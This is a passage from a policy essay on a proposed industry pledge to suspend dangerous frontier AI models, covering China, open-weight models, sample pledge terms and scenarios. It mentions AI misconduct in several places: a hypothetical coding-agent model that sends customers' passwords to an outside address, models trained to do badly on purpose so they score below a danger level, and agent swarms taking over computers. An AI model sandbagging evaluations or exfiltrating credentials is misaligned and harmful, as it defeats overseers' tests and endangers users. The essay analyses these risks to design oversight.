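China's Foreign Ministry was more guarded. Asked about Amodei's claim that a Chinese lead would endanger the United States, spokesperson Guo Jiakun condemned "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" and called on all parties to promote open and inclusive AI. In the remarks that Global Times reports, he didn't rule out a mutual slowdown. China's broader policy is less encouraging. Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026) describes China betting on open models and building a rival body for AI governance. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives a low rating to China's willingness to make and keep robust AI safety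 commitments.

Liu's complaint doesn't apply to a pledge that leaves open-weight models out, because such a pledge doesn't burden Moonshot or Alibaba and sends them customers. Zhang's complaint could still apply, because signatories that used their idle chips for training would return with a longer lead. To persuade anyone in Beijing, the signatories have to promise not to train on those chips and let outsiders check. It is uncertain whether that would be enough, and the Council on Foreign Relations article gives a reason for doubt. A company that signs mainly to help bring about a deal should therefore want a date on which the suspension lapses if no talks have begun.

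The AI Impacts blog questions this caution. It asks what would stop Altman, Musk, Amodei and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis from agreeing on a pause, and why nobody could propose the idea to China's leader. Competition law is one obstacle to an agreement between the companies. The question about China is fair, and a pledge that American companies had already carried out would at least give someone a reason to raise the idea there.

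### Whether open-weight models should stay outside on purpose

Microsoft and the other signatories of the July industry letter have a different worry, that a few companies will control a technology everyone depends on. They argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a handful of them creates "single points of failure". Open weights let many more people examine a model, find its weaknesses and build safeguards. When attackers use advanced AI, defenders need comparable models to detect and rehearse attacks. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared the letter in his first post on X, writing that open models strengthen safety and cybersecurity.

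The letter doesn't discuss suspensions, but they strengthen its case. A joint suspension is a single point of failure that someone triggers deliberately. If the evaluators were wrong, or a government had pressed the companies to act for political reasons, open-weight models would be the only capable ones still running. The July attack is a good example for the argument because Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate it. At a Council on Foreign Relations event, the writer Sebastian Mallaby observed that China, often accused of undermining Western cybersecurity, had helped maintain it in this case.

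The letter's signatories also accept the main objection to it, that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse once the weights are released. They conclude that governments should aim protections at demonstrated harms rather than prohibit the models.

Amodei agrees with much of the letter, including its claims of benefits for competition and customers' control. He doesn't accept that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and Anthropic says in its statement that the opposite is at least as likely. He worries most about biology. He also doubts that open weights spread power very far. In the exchange with Baker, he says they shift power partly to whoever owns the most chips, which roughly means the leading AI companies again and perhaps the hardware makers.

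Supporters of the letter could answer that a hospital running its own copy of a model on one rented server is still freer than one that depends on Anthropic, even if Anthropic owns far more chips. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to make every suspension cover every model. The evidence on attack and defence differs by field. Defenders can use a capable model to find and repair software flaws within weeks, so having access comparable to attackers' helps them a lot. A model that helps somebody make a virus doesn't give a hospital a similarly fast defence. The case for leaving open-weight models out of a suspension is therefore much stronger when the danger is hacking than when it is a biological attack.

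The letter's signatories include OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI, so most of the companies that might sign a suspension pledge have signed a defence of open weights. The model hosts Fireworks, Together AI, Baseten and Hugging Face signed too. If a pledge's drafter asks these hosts to drop all open-weight models during a suspension, the hosts will probably cite the letter in response. A request to drop only models that have failed a test for a specific danger is compatible with what they signed.

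### Sample terms

A company can sign without picking one of these positions, because it can accept different duties for different reasons. The terms below assume that an independent body runs the tests and issues the notices.

> (1) If the body finds a serious defect in a signatory's model, that signatory will take the model offline within 24 hours, whatever other companies do, until the body confirms a repair. The other signatories will run the same test on their own models within seven days and suspend any that fail. (2) If the body finds that models above a stated score on an agreed test (the danger level) could cause a catastrophe, all signatories will suspend every model above that level on the same day. None has to act unless all do. The body may let approved defenders keep their access. (3) Before a suspension under clause 2, and after each major open-weight release during it, the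 body will fine-tune the strongest open-weight models to remove their refusals and run the test on them. If one reaches the danger level, no suspension will begin, and any already in force will end after 14 days, unless the body finds that suspending would still lower the total risk. No signatory will publish the weights of a model above the danger level. (4) Clause 2 takes effect only when the hosts named in Annex A have promised not to sell access to models above the danger level during a suspension. Signatories will not use chips idled by the suspension to train stronger models, or rent them to hosts that have not made this promise. (5) In each week of a suspension, signatories will report to the body which models are off, how the idled chips are being used and how many large customers say they have moved to open-weight models. Hosts will report the growth in their traffic. The body will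 publish the totals and its latest results for open-weight models. (6) A suspension under clause 2 lapses after 90 days unless the signatories renew it.

The terms leave out a general slowdown because switching off products is a poor way to get one. The simplest option in the AI Futures Project's plan for American regulation would instead keep products online and stop frontier training, by requiring companies to use their computing power only to serve customers and leave the rest idle. A suspension frees chips for training, which this plan is meant to slow.

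The two remaining reasons need different rules on reciprocity. A company with a defective model has to act alone, since its competitors' models may be fine. Amodei offers some hope that others would copy a company that accepted this duty first. He says Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the employers they turned down which of its practices persuaded them, and that a few such messages usually make those employers take an interest. Mowshowitz likes the tactic but considers Anthropic's own standards woefully inadequate. If the danger is shared, the duty has to be reciprocal, because a company that withdrew its best model alone would send customers to an equally dangerous one.

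Paragraph 3 could have ended the suspension automatically when an open-weight model reached the danger level. That would be simpler, but any developer could then end a suspension by releasing such a model, and signatories that were losing money would have a reason to hope for a release. A review lets the body consider whether the use that moves to the open-weight model carries less risk than the suspended use did. The new model might, for example, need hardware that few attackers can rent. Lifland expects disputes over judgements like these, whoever makes them, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still rather give a government the power to block models than leave companies to weigh the risks.

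Signatories would all like their models to score just below the danger level, so the test must be protected from them. The AI Futures Project foresees the same temptation under its own plan and says a company might train a model to do badly on purpose. It suggests fine-tuning models on the tested tasks to bring out hidden ability, having auditors review the company's research for signs that it trained models to do badly, and keeping some of the benchmarks private.

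Reports are of little use unless somebody can check them. The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes, from organisations such as the testing group METR, could check them. He models these evaluators on the supervisors that regulators place inside banks, and wants them to verify safety commitments. Anthropic has begun working with some. An evaluator with an employee's access could see whether a model was off and whether its chips had been switched to training.

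### A defect in one closed model

Suppose the body discovers that one company's closed model sometimes sends customers' passwords to an outside address when working as a coding agent. No other model is known to do this.

The company takes the model offline within a day. It can offer customers an older model on the same chips, as Anthropic could offer Opus 4.8 when it withdrew Fable 5. The other signatories run the test within a week, and their models pass, stay online and gain some customers. Other customers move to open-weight models, but that hardly matters for this particular danger. Even if 80% of use moved to remaining models that carried 5% of the original risk, the suspension would remove 96% of that risk.

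How capable open-weight models are doesn't affect the decision, because Kimi K3 could be as strong as the faulty model and still not leak passwords. Hosts don't have to join the pledge either. An open-weight model that acquired the fault through distillation would be an exception. The body can check for this by running its test on the popular open-weight models, and a host that receives a bad result has a reason to act because its own customers' passwords are at risk.

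The futility argument is weakest here because others take over the sales without taking on the danger. OpenAI has taken a comparable step with a model that had no outside customers. According to reporters' notes quoted by Mowshowitz in *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman told reporters at the US Capitol that the model behind the Hugging Face attack was permanently deactivated.

A company that sells a defective product has more reason to keep quiet, because it will usually learn of the defect before anyone else and it alone bears the cost of suspension. This is a better reason to hesitate than anything to do with open weights, and the remedy is to have evaluators inside the company before the defect appears. With them in place, a company should be willing to sign the first paragraph even if no host or Chinese developer ever joins.

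### A danger shared by every model at the frontier

Suppose the body confirms Amodei's fear and finds that every closed model at the current frontier can direct a swarm of agents that takes over computers faster than their owners can clean them.

The first step is to establish where the danger begins. The table illustrates this with ECI scores, assuming that the best open-weight model scores 162 and that open-weight models improve by 12 points a year. In practice, the body would use a hacking test, on which the distances could be quite different.

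| Danger level | Distance from the best open-weight model | What the terms require | Time before an open-weight model gets there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 174 | 12 points | All signatories suspend models above the level | About a year |
| 167 | 5 points | The same | About 5 months |
| 160 | Already passed | No suspension, unless it would still lower the total risk | None |

In the first two rows, the signatories can keep selling closed models that score below the danger level. These would include Fable 5, which scores 162.5 and is about as good as any open-weight model in the example. Customers would then have less reason to leave, the companies would keep much of their income, and most of the idled chips would have a legitimate use. A pledge that withdrew every closed model would lose these benefits and send the whole market to open-weight models.

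Hosts have nothing to remove on the first day of such a suspension, because no open-weight model has reached the level. Their promise concerns models that don't exist yet, so it should be easier to sign than a duty to drop models their customers already use. It is best to ask for it early.

The value of five months depends on the danger. If the danger is hacking, approved defenders could use the suspended models to find and repair the flaws that a swarm would exploit, which would also meet the industry letter's demand for comparable tools. If the danger is biological, five months would barely be enough time to start work on vaccines. In that case, a company would be signing mainly to give governments time to agree, and it should first ask whether any government intends to use that time.

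Suppose the danger level is 167 and, in the fifth month, Moonshot, which hasn't signed, publishes a model that reaches it. The American hosts keep their promise not to offer the model, but Tencent offers it, and anyone can download the files. The body has 14 days to look at the weekly reports. If the files need an expensive server and the hosts that offer them cut off suspicious customers, the suspension may still keep the swarm away from most attackers, and the body can extend it. If attackers have already moved, keeping the closed models off mainly hurts defenders, and the signatories should switch them back on with their monitoring running.
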